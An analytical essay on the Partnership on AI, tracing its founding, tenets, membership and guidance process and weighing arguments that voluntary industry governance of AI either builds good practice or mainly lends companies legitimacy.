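# The Partnership on AI and what it shows about voluntary governance of AI by industry

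## How the Partnership on AI was founded and what it set out to do

The Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society (PAI) is a non-profit organisation in which technology companies, universities, charities, campaign groups and media organisations try to agree on good practice for artificial intelligence. Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it in September 2016. By 2026 it had more than 150 member organisations, which it calls partners, in over 20 countries. It holds meetings, runs research projects and publishes recommendations, but it cannot inspect a company's systems, certify a product or punish anyone who disregards its advice.

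In 2016, governments had written almost no laws specifically for AI, and the companies building it were offering to develop standards with outsiders' help before anyone required them to. The Partnership is one of the longest-running results of that offer, so its history is a fair basis for judging how much voluntary governance by industry can achieve.

### From private talks to a launch

Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research lab in Redmond and became the Partnership's founding chair, later recalled in the Partnership on AI's *Meet the PAI Changemakers* that the idea came from conversations among the field's scientific leaders. According to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016), scientists at the five companies had been talking for about a year, and during 2016 they began to discuss setting up a joint non-profit.

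The public learned of the companies' plan on 1 September 2016, four weeks before they announced anything. Markoff (2016), in *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, reported that people in the industry were worried that regulators would step in to write rules for their work. They were therefore designing a "self-policing organization", though how it would function was still unclear. The researchers had been discussing AI's effects on jobs and transport, among other issues that The New York Times called more tangible than the killer machines of films. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Code of Ethics for Smart Machines* suggested that the companies wanted to head off government regulation at least as much as they wanted to protect people.

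That reading is plausible, but it rests on a reporter's inference and on sources who would not give their names. None of the founders mentioned regulation as a motive in their launch statements. The anonymity also bothered some readers. mathbabe's *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings* (2016) complained that outsiders could not see how insiders at five enormously powerful companies thought about benefit and harm, or about who gets harmed.

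The partnership was formally announced on 28 September at the New York headquarters of IBM's Watson division. Conn (2016), in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*, listed its six leaders. Horvitz and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, were co-chairs. The other four were Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, Francesca Rossi, an AI ethics researcher at IBM, Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, and Greg Corrado of Google. All six did or ran research for firms that were competing hard to sell the results. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, described the group as a way of breaking down barriers between these rival teams and wrote of building "new models of engagement, collaboration, and accountability".

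### The worries it answered

AI had improved quickly over the previous five years, mostly through deep learning, a method in which software loosely modelled on the brain learns patterns from large amounts of data. Speech recognition and machine translation had become good enough to sell. In March 2016 a DeepMind program had beaten one of the world's best players at the board game Go.

Horvitz and Ethan Fast, a doctoral student at Stanford, had studied public views of AI by analysing thirty years of New York Times articles about it. Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* reported their finding that discussion had risen sharply since 2009 and had been more optimistic than pessimistic throughout the thirty years. But worries about loss of control of AI, ethical problems with its uses and damage to work had grown in recent years.

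The founders gave these worries unequal attention. In the same interview with Xconomy, Horvitz chose examples close to the products then on sale. Companies were training systems on data with hidden biases, and often nobody noticed until a system had made a bad decision about someone. A doctor might want to know why a program had flagged a patient as likely to return to hospital, but the program could not provide a reason. Loss of control received less attention, although Horvitz knew the subject well from organising a study around 2009 in which AI researchers assessed the likelihood of superintelligence. In the press, Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, listed job losses among the rational fears and machines that improve themselves beyond human oversight among the irrational, or at least premature, ones.

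Parloff also thought the Partnership was meant, in part, to defuse public concern, and the companies were fairly open about this. Herbrich said in a prepared statement that the new body would "improve customer trust and benefit society", and LeCun spoke of people's trust in industrial researchers. A company can earn trust by behaving better or by associating with well-regarded partners, and much of the later argument about the Partnership is over which of these happened.

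### Purposes and tenets

An early version of the Partnership on AI's *About Us* page lists the founders' four goals. The Partnership would develop and share best practices for researching, testing and releasing AI. It would improve public understanding of the technology, including its drawbacks. It would provide an open platform where researchers could talk with people from law, government, civil liberties groups and the wider public, and would ensure that those people had the knowledge and resources to participate fully. It would also encourage ambitious uses of AI for social good.

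The Partnership divided its work into six "thematic pillars": AI in safety-critical settings; fairness, transparency and accountability; labour and the economy; collaboration between people and AI systems; AI's influence on society; and AI for social good. The safety pillar covered AI in places such as hospitals and vehicles, where a mistake can kill someone, a narrower scope than its name may suggest to a reader in 2026. The list of best practices included "containment", which means keeping a system within set limits, but no pillar dealt specifically with the most capable general-purpose systems, hardly any of which existed in 2016.

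Members also agreed to eight principles, published as the Partnership on AI's *Tenets*. They promise to spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible, to inform the public and listen to it, to keep research and debate open on AI's ethical, social, economic and legal effects, and to involve businesses that know particular fields. They also agree that people should be able to understand how AI systems work, and promise to build a culture of cooperation and trust among AI scientists and engineers.

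The fourth tenet holds that AI research and development should be "actively engaged with and accountable to a broad range of stakeholders". The sixth lists five aims, including safety. Members work to protect privacy, respect the interests of everyone AI may affect, keep researchers socially responsible, and ensure that the technology "is robust, reliable, trustworthy, and operates within secure constraints". They also oppose uses of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights.

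These commitments are not trivial, but they are very hard to break. The tenets include no test for "robust", don't specify to whom a company must account, and attach no consequence to failure. Under the preamble, members need only "believe in and endeavor to uphold" the list, and The Verge (2018) reported that joining involved no legally binding promises. A company could therefore release a faulty system and remain in good standing under the text, as long as it had tried to uphold the tenets.

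### The promise not to lobby

In its launch announcement, reprinted in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the Partnership said it "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies." The promise mattered because five technology giants forming a group would obviously be suspected of planning to press for weak laws. But it was only a statement of intention, which eWeek described as holding "for the moment at least", and it applied only to the Partnership, so each founding company remained free to lobby on its own.

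The Partnership's later *Frequently Asked Questions* still denied that it was a lobbying organisation but added that it meant to be a resource for policymakers, for example through research on the effects of particular AI systems and on policies for them. According to its own *Progress Through Partnership*, the Partnership held its first policy forum in 2023, formed a steering committee on policy, and in 2025 contributed to drafting the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. Advising officials on a draft differs from lobbying for a client's interest, and a body with this much expertise arguably ought to give such advice. Still, by 2025 the Partnership was much closer to lawmaking than its 2016 announcement had suggested it would be.

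### Ten years of growth

Apple was absent at the launch. SiliconANGLE's *Tech giants form partnership to promote ethical AI development* (2016) quoted Horvitz saying that talks with the company were under way, and Apple joined in January 2017. Vanian (2017), in *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*, described the Partnership as focused on spreading the message that AI can do good for society, a more modest aim than its founders had claimed. The Partnership's later materials sometimes count Apple, slightly inaccurately, among the companies that led its formation in 2016.

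The same announcement, quoted in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017), named six directors from outside the founding companies and Apple. They came from OpenAI (then a non-profit laboratory), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the University of California at Berkeley, the American Civil Liberties Union, the MacArthur Foundation and the Peterson Institute for International Economics. Nearly two dozen more members, including Intel, eBay, Salesforce and SAP, joined later in 2017, though Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017) still called the Partnership an "industry-led" effort. In October, Terah Lyons, a former policy adviser to the United States government's chief technology officer, became its first executive director.

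The Partnership on AI began its substantive work with working groups, in which partners' staff and outside experts draft its output on a particular subject. Its *Working Group Charters* introduced three groups with more than 150 participants. The first examined how to reduce the harm of AI to individual workers and labour markets. The second studied fair, transparent and accountable AI, and the third studied AI in safety-critical settings. Each group had one co-chair from a company and one from elsewhere. For instance, Verity Harding of DeepMind and Edward Felten of Princeton University led the fairness group. The Partnership's chronology lists a fourth group for 2018, on AI's social effects.

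On 16 October 2018 the Partnership announced its first Chinese member, the search company Baidu. Dai reported in the South China Morning Post that the Partnership had more than 70 members by then, and quoted Lyons calling the admission an important step towards "a truly global partnership". Baidu later left. IndiaAI reported that the company cited financial constraints, said it still shared the Partnership's vision, and was discussing a renewal. The report also described growing tension between the United States and China, which may have contributed to the departure, though Baidu did not cite it. The Partnership's chronology of its first decade doesn't mention Baidu's joining or leaving.

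The digital-rights group Access Now also left, resigning in October 2020 in protest at how little the companies had changed. Rebecca Finlay, a board member, succeeded Lyons, first in an acting role and then as chief executive from October 2021. In 2023, Jerremy Holland, Apple's director of AI research, replaced Horvitz as chair (Partnership on AI, 2023). In March 2026, the Partnership appointed new board leaders from the BBC's research arm, the bank Capital One and the non-profit sector.

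Membership kept rising. In its annual report for 2024, the Partnership counted 126 partners in 16 countries. The Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) reported more than 150 partners in over 20 countries by July 2026, when partners met in Geneva alongside a United Nations dialogue on AI governance. In October 2026, the Partnership also began work on AI and psychological well-being and admitted eight partners concerned with mental health.

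The Partnership on AI marked its anniversary with a strategic plan for 2027 to 2031. According to the summary on its anniversary page, the plan focuses on trust in the "AI value chain", meaning the organisations that build, adapt, sell and use an AI system, with particular attention to human connection, well-being and shared prosperity. The summary mentions five priorities without listing them and gives August 2026 as the date for the full text.

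Two projects that the Partnership announced in Geneva are more concrete. In the Global AI Progress Hub, organisations will record what they are doing about responsible AI and with what results, and an annual report will assess whether those actions have real effects. In a press release that KBEW 98 Country carried, Finlay said that the field has plenty of principles and "what it lacks is proof". The Hub opens to the public in spring 2027. It will rely on information that organisations choose to submit, and the release does not specify how anyone will check this information.

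### What kind of body it is

A multi-stakeholder body is an organisation in which companies, researchers and civil society (such as campaign groups, charities and unions) deliberate on a shared problem. The Partnership describes itself this way and says it became such a body in 2017, when the six outside directors joined. A body can fit this description even if some participants have much more influence than others.

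Self-regulation means rules that an industry sets for itself and enforces, if at all, without a state. It can include sanctions, as when newspapers agree by contract to print the corrections their press council orders. The label fits the Partnership only loosely, though early press coverage applied it. The Partnership is broader than an industry policing itself because outsiders help write what it publishes. It is also weaker than such a press council because it has no comparable contract.

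The Partnership publishes voluntary recommendations, and there is no penalty for not following them. A partner may make a recommendation part of its daily practice, try it on one product, only praise it publicly, or ignore it.

The Partnership tries to push partners towards the first of these by persuasion and practical help. A steering committee of partners and other experts, the later equivalent of a working group, advises on the guidance. Some organisations then volunteer for a pilot, in which they assess their current practices, decide which systems to improve, and report on the attempt, according to the Partnership on AI's *How We Work*. The Partnership turns the findings into templates and tools for others. It lists changes in its partners' practice among the outcomes it wants, so it has accepted being judged on them.

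Companies' consent matters at every step, including the choice of subject. The Partnership's criteria for starting a line of work include whether partners are committed to it, such as with money or staff time, and whether they might adopt the result. These criteria make sense for a body that depends on goodwill, since guidance that no company will adopt changes nothing. But they could also steer the Partnership away from the subjects on which companies least want to change.

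Supporters and critics of the Partnership agree that it can only convene, advise and publish, and cannot compel anyone. They disagree about whether this is enough to change what its members build and sell.

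## The case for a forum that companies join by choice

The Partnership's defenders argue that governments were not ready to write good rules for AI, and that a forum without powers could meanwhile get companies and outsiders to agree on good practice. Terah Lyons, the first executive director, made this case most fully. Her successor, Rebecca Finlay, has kept most of her argument but gives the law a larger role.

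### Slow governments and guarded companies

Lyons, who had worked on AI policy in the Obama White House, thought that almost no government was prepared to govern AI. She told VentureBeat in 2019 that officials lacked the technical capacity to understand the field and turn that understanding into effective policy. In another interview, Farrar (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Society*, asked her about Elon Musk's comparison of AI regulation with seat belts. The United States took ten years to require seat belts in cars while road deaths rose, and Musk thought AI regulation could not wait that long. Lyons replied that it was not too late to regulate AI "yet", but that nearly every country had too few technical experts making policy.

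The seat-belt story supports acting before there is a law. It gives less support to the idea that industry can manage without one, because Musk was complaining about how long the law took to pass.

Even if officials lacked the knowledge, the companies had it, and the Partnership's task was to get them to share it. Lyons said she was asking the industry to show "more vulnerability" than it was used to and to bring its hardest questions to other members for scrutiny. A company that admits a fault to a regulator risks a penalty, so it may speak more freely where no regulator is present. Lyons did not say this so directly, but the case for a forum without powers depends on something like it.

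The evidence that a voluntary forum makes companies more open is thin. In 2024 Finlay argued, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Sharing AI Mistakes*, that a culture of safety depends on disclosure, and pointed to a system for reporting AI incidents that the Partnership had helped researchers develop. When her interviewer remarked that such openness was rare, she agreed, even though the Partnership had existed for eight years. She also said that AI could learn from the disclosures required of financial firms, which suggests that regulation can get companies to talk too.

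Lyons placed much of her hope in individuals. She told VentureBeat that AI research leaders who had known one another in academia, not the companies' communications departments, had created the Partnership. She wanted to give engineers and researchers the tools and information to press for better decisions inside their companies. This approach seems plausible for choices engineers control, such as how to document a dataset, but much less so for a launch date or a business model.

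### What non-profits gain

Sam Gregory directs WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights. He based his argument for taking part on the history of social media. In the MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI*, he said that companies built the platforms without input from civil society, and that the consequences included disinformation, harassment and even violence. Eric Horvitz argued in the same article that consulting civil society groups early can catch stereotyping and discrimination before they become part of an AI system.

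A small non-profit has few other ways to reach the engineers who make these choices. MacArthur wrote that many of the participants would rarely meet otherwise, though it was not a neutral source, since it had given the Partnership $2.6 million since 2017. Lyons gave the example of a working group on AI-generated media that had brought social media companies together with the BBC and The New York Times, for conversations that she said were happening nowhere else.

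Terah Lyons acknowledged that the Partnership could not expect underfunded non-profits to turn up without pay and other support. She also insisted that companies "can't veto our work" for making them look bad. In the *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (2018), she had told a congressional subcommittee that partners would contribute to the Partnership's decisions but "never individually dictate" them.

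But a company without a veto can still have far more influence than a non-profit. It may hold information that everyone else needs, or make clear that it will not follow a recommendation it dislikes. The defenders' argument therefore assumes that companies listen to the non-profits in the forum, and critics of the Partnership dispute that they do.

Many non-profits have stayed. The Partnership on AI (2025) listed among its partners for 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union, the free-expression group Article 19, and the AI Now Institute, a prominent critic of large technology companies. Others have joined more recently, including the engineering consortium MLCommons, whose head, Rebecca Weiss, told the Partnership on AI that collaboration with the wider AI community was key to building better ways of measuring AI systems. These groups presumably benefit from membership, but their staying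 or joining is weak evidence that companies change course at their request.

Some outside researchers also see a use for such a forum. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) described multi-stakeholder bodies as one way to spread influence over AI beyond the companies that build it, and used the Partnership as their example. But they thought an assembly of randomly selected citizens, advised by experts, would have a stronger claim to democratic legitimacy.

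### From shared practice to law

A company that restricts or labels what its AI produces may lose customers to a rival that does neither. Each company then has a reason to wait for the others to act first, and an agreement among them could remove that reason. The Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), its framework for images, sound and video that software has generated or altered, lists "avoiding a race to the bottom" among its aims.

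Nobody would enforce the standards, but Lyons told VentureBeat that companies would feel compelled to enact them because they were helping to set them. The Partnership on AI still made a similar argument in 2026, writing after its Geneva forum that people tend to want to implement solutions they have built together.

This assumes that members act on what they agree to. A company that helps write a recommendation can also help keep it undemanding, in which case high adoption would not be much of an achievement.

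Finlay's interviewer also asked how the Partnership could reach organisations that don't join, since those that do are probably inclined to behave well already. Finlay did not claim that it could. She said that governments should protect citizens from harm and that nothing the Partnership does should stop "appropriate regulation". Its guidance was for organisations that want to act responsibly and need to know what "good" looks like. Civil society and academics would help define "good", and the Partnership would help policymakers see where regulation is useful.

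Finlay had taken much the same position a year earlier. In the Tallberg Foundation's *Can AI Be Regulated?* (2023), she said that self-regulation has to begin while researchers are still developing a system, but is not enough. She objected to a debate that offered only hard law or no law, and wanted governments to use the whole range of measures in between. That year, the Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* (2023) described its planned guidance for large AI models as something to "complement, not replace" regulation.

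On this view, voluntary guidance can serve as a trial run for law. Companies try out a practice and report what went wrong, and lawmakers can then draw on that experience. The Partnership on AI used its own framework and case studies this way in Europe, where it joined a working group on a code of practice for transparency about AI-generated content. Companies can choose whether to follow that code, but it is meant to help implement the AI Act, which is binding.

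The same sequence could also slow legislation down, if politicians decide that the industry is handling the matter or that they should wait for the trial to finish. The defenders assume that the help outweighs the delay. Finlay promised that the Partnership would not stand in the way of regulation, but the delay could happen without anyone intending it.

### How the Partnership makes a document

The synthetic media framework is a good example of the process because the Partnership published both a draft and a final text. The Partnership first chooses a subject. According to its *Our Process*, the subject should suit the skills and data that partners can supply, need a public voice from a non-profit, and fill a gap in existing work. The Partnership also considers how committed partners are, so companies can weaken guidance at this first step by showing no interest.

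The Partnership on AI's partners had been discussing synthetic media since 2018, and its *PAI Developing Ethical Guidelines for Synthetic Media* named Adobe and Microsoft, alongside WITNESS, as leaders of the project to develop the guidelines. Both companies had a commercial stake in the rules they were helping to write, but they also knew a lot about how the tools worked.

The Partnership on AI began drafting its code of conduct for synthetic media in March 2022. According to its *PAI Seeks Public Comment on the Synthetic Media Code of Conduct* (2022), it held seven meetings and more than 25 sessions with individual stakeholders before asking the public for comments. It also listed unsettled questions, including how to make the code more concrete and whether it should apply to children. The *Synthetic Media Code of Conduct* (2022) was the third version, and comments on it closed on 9 September.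 The final framework followed in February 2023, with some substantial changes.

| Subject | Draft of 2022 | Final text of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Commitments, beginning "we will" | Recommendations |
| Detection by platforms | Publish detection rates and what happens to detected content | Use reasonable methods to find harmful synthetic media, with no mention of publishing rates |
| Data from tools that generate media | Share relevant data with efforts to build detectors | Support research into what data to collect and report |
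| Toolmakers' policies on use | Publish them, follow them, enforce them and report on them | Publish them and seek to enforce them |
| Distributors' duty to disclose | Disclose synthetic elements in media they created or introduced | Disclose other people's synthetic content when they confidently detect it |

Most of these changes made the text less demanding, although the last one extended disclosure to material that users upload. The loss of the detection rates matters most, because they would have let outsiders compare platforms. The final text includes no explanation for the changes and doesn't identify who asked for them. Companies had an obvious interest in several, but there may have been other reasons. The passage on data, for example, mentions the need to balance transparency against privacy.

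The next step is to find named supporters. Ten organisations backed the framework at its launch, among them OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe, the BBC and WITNESS. Microsoft was not one of them, although it had helped lead the project. Meedan, a non-profit that makes software for fact-checkers, reported that Microsoft joined later, along with Google and Meta. Supporters agreed to join a "community of practice" and to contribute a case example every year. The Partnership said it would not audit or certify them, so a company could sign and carry on much as before, or not sign at all.

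The launch statements in the Partnership on AI's *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media* were warm and mostly general. Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, called the recommendations a "necessary step" towards society working out how to handle the challenges of AI. Jatin Aythora, the BBC's director of research and development, looked forward to reflecting the work in the BBC's editorial guidelines "as appropriate". No other statement came closer to naming a rule that the speaker's own organisation would change.

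The non-profits were more specific about whom the framework might help. Jacobo Castellanos of WITNESS wanted ethical boundaries set early in a technology's development for the sake of civic journalists and human rights defenders. When Meedan joined, its director of research, Scott Hale, said clear guidance on disclosure would help responsible publishers avoid adding to the confusion about what is real online.

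Finally, signatories report on how they have used the guidance. In *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*, an interview with the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Partnership said it had required a case study from all 18. The Partnership's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025) draws general lessons from these case studies, which it describes as a "limited sample". Finlay has presented them both as a form of accountability and as lessons for other organisations. They are better suited to providing lessons. A company's account of a difficult labelling decision can help others facing the same one, but readers cannot tell what the company left out.

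### What the Partnership counts as success

A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its activities lead to the effects it wants. In the version it adopted in 2021, the Partnership promised meetings that include the people most at risk from AI, useful resources and recommendations, and public reports showing progress in partners' practice and in policy. It hoped these would contribute to a more inclusive community of partners, a better-informed public, new government policies and changes in what partners do.

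The Partnership said it would measure its success by the three results. This standard was fairly easy to meet, because the Partnership can hold a meeting or publish a guide whether or not any company changes a product. Only the progress reports would take company behaviour into account.

The 2026 version runs from "Discovery" and "Guidance" through "Scale" to "Impact". The Global AI Progress Hub and its companion report are meant to supply evidence for the later stages. In its July announcement, the Partnership on AI (2026) named BBC StoryWorks and a New America series on AI for "middle powers" among the Hub's early contributors. The Partnership also plans to track actions that governments and others promise at international summits.

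The annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, will draw on the Hub's records, and a working group with members from inside and outside the Partnership will guide the report's method. The Partnership on AI calls the report independent, but it will run the Hub itself, and its partners are helping to pay for the work. Finlay said the field needs a "verified" baseline of good practice, which is a high standard for records that organisations supply about themselves.

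Neither project has yet produced anything the public can use. The Hub is some months from opening to the public, and the July announcement gave no date for the first report. As of late November 2026, the Partnership on AI's latest posts had not announced the release of the Hub, the report or the full strategic plan, which was due in August.

Another recent project gives a better idea of how the Partnership might measure companies' conduct. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) described a study in which Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya assessed how well 13 providers publicly document the effects of their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. They reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for items such as usage information and incident reports. Because the researchers choose the evidence, this method is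 harder for companies to turn to their advantage than a hub that depends on their submissions. But it relies on public documents, so a provider could score well by describing its practices thoroughly without improving them.

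## The case that the Partnership gave companies credit without constraint

Some of the Partnership's most serious critics had been inside it. They argued that companies gained a reputation for responsibility by meeting with respected non-profits, though the Partnership did not require the companies to change. Access Now made a large part of this argument in its resignation letter of October 2020. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had been a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, a member institution, had published a broader version ten months earlier.

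### Why Access Now joined and why it left

Access Now gives technical help to people whose digital rights are at risk and campaigns for laws to protect them. It joined the Partnership on AI in 2019 as one of nine new partners. According to the Partnership's *New Partners To Strengthen Global Community of Practice*, the Partnership chose all nine for their ability to advance joint research.

Access Now wanted more than research. When it announced that it was joining, it wrote that ethical principles could "only be a first step" and had to be accompanied by new "binding safeguards" and enforcement of the existing ones. It hoped to help create and enforce ways of holding people accountable when AI harmed human rights. The Partnership had never offered this, so Access Now may have joined the wrong organisation. But it had stated its terms publicly at the outset, so the Partnership presumably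 knew what it wanted.

Access Now published its resignation letter on 13 October 2020, after about a year as a member. It thanked the Partnership for "a good learning experience" but complained that civil society had less and less of a role, that the companies had not changed their attitude, and that the Partnership's publications could not match Access Now's own positions. The first two complaints are factual claims that evidence could in principle settle, while the third is a disagreement about aims.

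Access Now described "an increasingly smaller role" for civil society but gave no examples. The membership figures don't support that claim, since the Partnership on AI's annual report for 2020 counted 52 non-profits and only 17 companies among its 98 partners. But those figures don't show who chose the subjects or whose objections were reflected in the final text. Outsiders had little chance of finding out, because the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers (VentureBeat, 2020). Access Now could see more as a member, though a year is a short time in which to observe a trend.

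Access Now said only that it "did not find" that the Partnership had changed companies' attitude or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. A company could have changed its practices without telling Access Now. But Access Now was less likely to miss regular consultation, because a prominent digital-rights group would be among the first organisations a company consulted.

Access Now and the Partnership had different aims for dangerous technologies. Access Now supported "red lines" and assessments of a system's impact on human rights, and it wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. The Partnership had published an educational resource on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Its members included Amazon and Microsoft, which VentureBeat called some of the best-known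 vendors of facial recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were also members, and all three had led or supported bans.

Even if the Partnership had given non-profits a large role and made companies far more attentive, it would still have been very unlikely to call for a ban that two of its founders opposed. Access Now seems to have understood this, since it wrote that the Partnership's outputs "cannot match" its own positions. Someone who thinks bans are a mistake can dismiss this complaint and still be troubled by the other two.

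### The Partnership's reply

Terah Lyons responded for the Partnership in an interview with VentureBeat, saying that it was working closely with technology companies on their behaviour and hoped for results over the following year. She argued that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the Partnership, which had been running programmes for only two years, would need longer to "meaningfully move the needle". She said companies had already made some "incremental choices" as a result of taking part.

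This came close to conceding the point about companies, at least for the time being. The example she named was Facebook and Microsoft joining a challenge to develop software that detects deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI. Joining a research challenge is useful, but it falls well short of changing a product. She also said that the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled those problems internally, but she declined to name the organisations that had taken part, so nobody outside could check the claim.

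Speaking about facial recognition, Lyons said that the Partnership considered where it could have the most impact on each topic and would not always be the right body to take a stance. This policy is reasonable for a small organisation, but like the Partnership's criteria for choosing projects, it can lead the Partnership to avoid working on what companies least want to change.

VentureBeat also raised the subject of corporate power. The week before, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, all of them partners, were monopolies. Lyons said that the Partnership had produced no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies. It did have a project on sharing AI's economic benefits more widely. A young non-profit can't study everything, and these gaps don't prove that any company blocked the work, but they were in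 areas where the Partnership's largest members had a lot to lose.

### Which laws companies prefer

Ochigame's argument is one explanation for such gaps. In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, published in The Intercept in 2019, Ochigame described three ways a government can treat a controversial technology. It can pass no law and leave companies to follow ethical principles voluntarily. It can pass a moderate law that encourages or requires technical adjustments that don't affect profits much. Or it can pass a restrictive law that limits or bans the technology's use.

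Ochigame argued that technology companies tend to support no law or a moderate one and to oppose restrictive ones. In 2019, San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley in California and Somerville in Massachusetts banned facial recognition. Microsoft, meanwhile, was lobbying for less restrictive legislation, most notably in Washington state, that would require adjustments such as tests for bias. A company can improve its software until it passes a test and keep selling it, but it can't sell to customers who are banned from using it. Some large firms may even prefer a moderate law to none, because they can afford specialised compliance teams more easily than smaller rivals can.

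On this account, talk of "ethical AI" helps companies by shifting attention from whether anyone should use a technology to how companies should build it. The Partnership usually produces sets of responsible practices, which suit that purpose well. Ochigame concluded that the industry promoted ethical AI as a "strategic lobbying effort" and had drawn in universities to make the effort respectable.

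The evidence shows that the Partnership's output suited the companies, but not that they created the Partnership for that purpose or that it weakened any law. All four city bans passed while the Partnership existed, and some of its members were campaigning for such bans. Any public credit the companies gained from the Partnership was not enough to prevent the bans.

Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reported that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused large technology firms of "ethics washing", by which he meant paying for academic debate to create an illusion of action and stall real regulation.

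Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018), in *AI Now Report 2018*, were less concerned with motives. They wrote that ethical commitments have "little measurable effect" on how companies develop software unless companies tie them directly to accountability and to daily work. They thought codes could help if backed by enforceable mechanisms answerable to the public interest. The Partnership's tenets do not meet that condition, since they attach no consequence to a breach. Whittaker and colleagues asked governments to strengthen the agencies that already oversee sectors such as health and education, and to regulate facial recognition stringently. They also wanted communities to have the right to reject the technology.

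This report fits poorly with Ochigame's thesis. According to Ochigame, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind had partly funded the AI Now Institute, and its two founders also held positions at Google and Microsoft. Yet they asked for the kind of law that companies tend to resist. Ochigame acknowledged that some of the work on AI ethics was useful and nuanced, but maintained that most of the well-funded work followed the industry's preferences.

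### What a respected name is worth

Legitimation is the public trust that a company gains by associating with respected non-profits, whether or not it behaves any better. Suppose a civil liberties group joins a forum to argue for tight restrictions, and the forum publishes recommendations that companies find acceptable. The companies can truthfully say that a civil liberties group took part. A busy legislator may assume that the group is satisfied with the recommendations, even if it lost every argument.

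In an internal message, one of Ochigame's colleagues wrote that the Partnership's association with the ACLU, MIT and others "practically ends up serving a legitimating function", and that no non-profit had any power in it. The companies get this credit even if they sincerely want advice and the non-profits give it honestly.

The Partnership has used non-profits' names in its own publications. Its *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) carried praise from WITNESS, the equality group PolicyLink and UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions. Christina Colclough of UNI Global wrote that the Partnership offered "invaluable spaces" in which to meet and learn. A year later, the federation was no longer listed as a partner.

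The Partnership on AI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) says that Rebecca Finlay attended the British government's AI Safety Summit "to represent civil society". The Partnership had some basis for this, as it classed 74 of its 119 partners as civil society. But the 74 included the foundation of a software trade association and OpenAI, which the Partnership had listed as a company in 2019 and 2020. Its board also had a new chair from Apple. Many campaign groups would not choose such a body to speak for them to governments.

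None of this shows that the Partnership won the founding companies the trust they had hoped to gain. A critic would need evidence that legislators or the public had treated a company more leniently because it was a member. Ochigame described attempts to influence legislation but did not show that effect.

### The debate inside the MIT Media Lab

In December 2018 Ochigame and three colleagues urged Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, to leave the Partnership. They objected to the Partnership's efforts to influence legislation, including a draft statement on algorithms that help decide whom to jail before trial. Ochigame argued that the "only viable strategy" for universities and non-profits was to quit, publicly explain why and form a rival alliance. A colleague suggested that the lab redirect the money it spent on the Partnership to organisations doing more substantial work on criminal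 justice.

Ito shared some of their concerns. He wrote to David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma, that civil society was poorly represented in industry groups and that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say". He kept the lab in the Partnership anyway. Ochigame attributed this to ties between companies and universities that were too convenient to break, and described Ito raising moral concerns with executives while asking them for money. The Partnership's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) still lists the lab as a partner.

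In January 2019 the researchers joined a meeting between Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, one of the Partnership's first co-chairs. According to The Intercept, the two men discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort, though they said their original intentions had been nobler.

This would be a remarkable admission from a founder of the Partnership, but the evidence is stronger for Ito than for Suleyman. Ochigame quoted a message in which Ito wrote that Suleyman had meant the Partnership to be more than whitewashing, and that it was "just taking the trajectory that these things take". The only evidence of Suleyman's view is Ochigame's summary of a private conversation, which seems to have been about AI ethics in general. Neither man responded to requests for comment.

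Ochigame took part in these events and had taken a side. Ochigame had urged Ito to quit, had volunteered for a group that wants to abolish prisons, and had stopped working in Ito's group in August 2019 after Ito acknowledged taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Ochigame disclosed all of this. The emails are good evidence because people wrote them at the time, but Ochigame chose which ones to quote. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues later reprinted the essay in *Economies of Virtue*, which shows that scholars took it seriously but doesn't corroborate what anyone said in a meeting.

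### Who else left

If many non-profits had shared these views, more of them would probably have resigned. The Partnership's partner lists suggest that a few did leave, mostly without explaining why.

| Organisation | Still named as a partner | Missing from the list by |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | May 2017 | January 2020 |
| Access Now | January 2020 | February 2021 |
| Amnesty International | January 2020 | February 2021 |
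| UNI Global Union | January 2020 | February 2021 |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | February 2021 | March 2024 |

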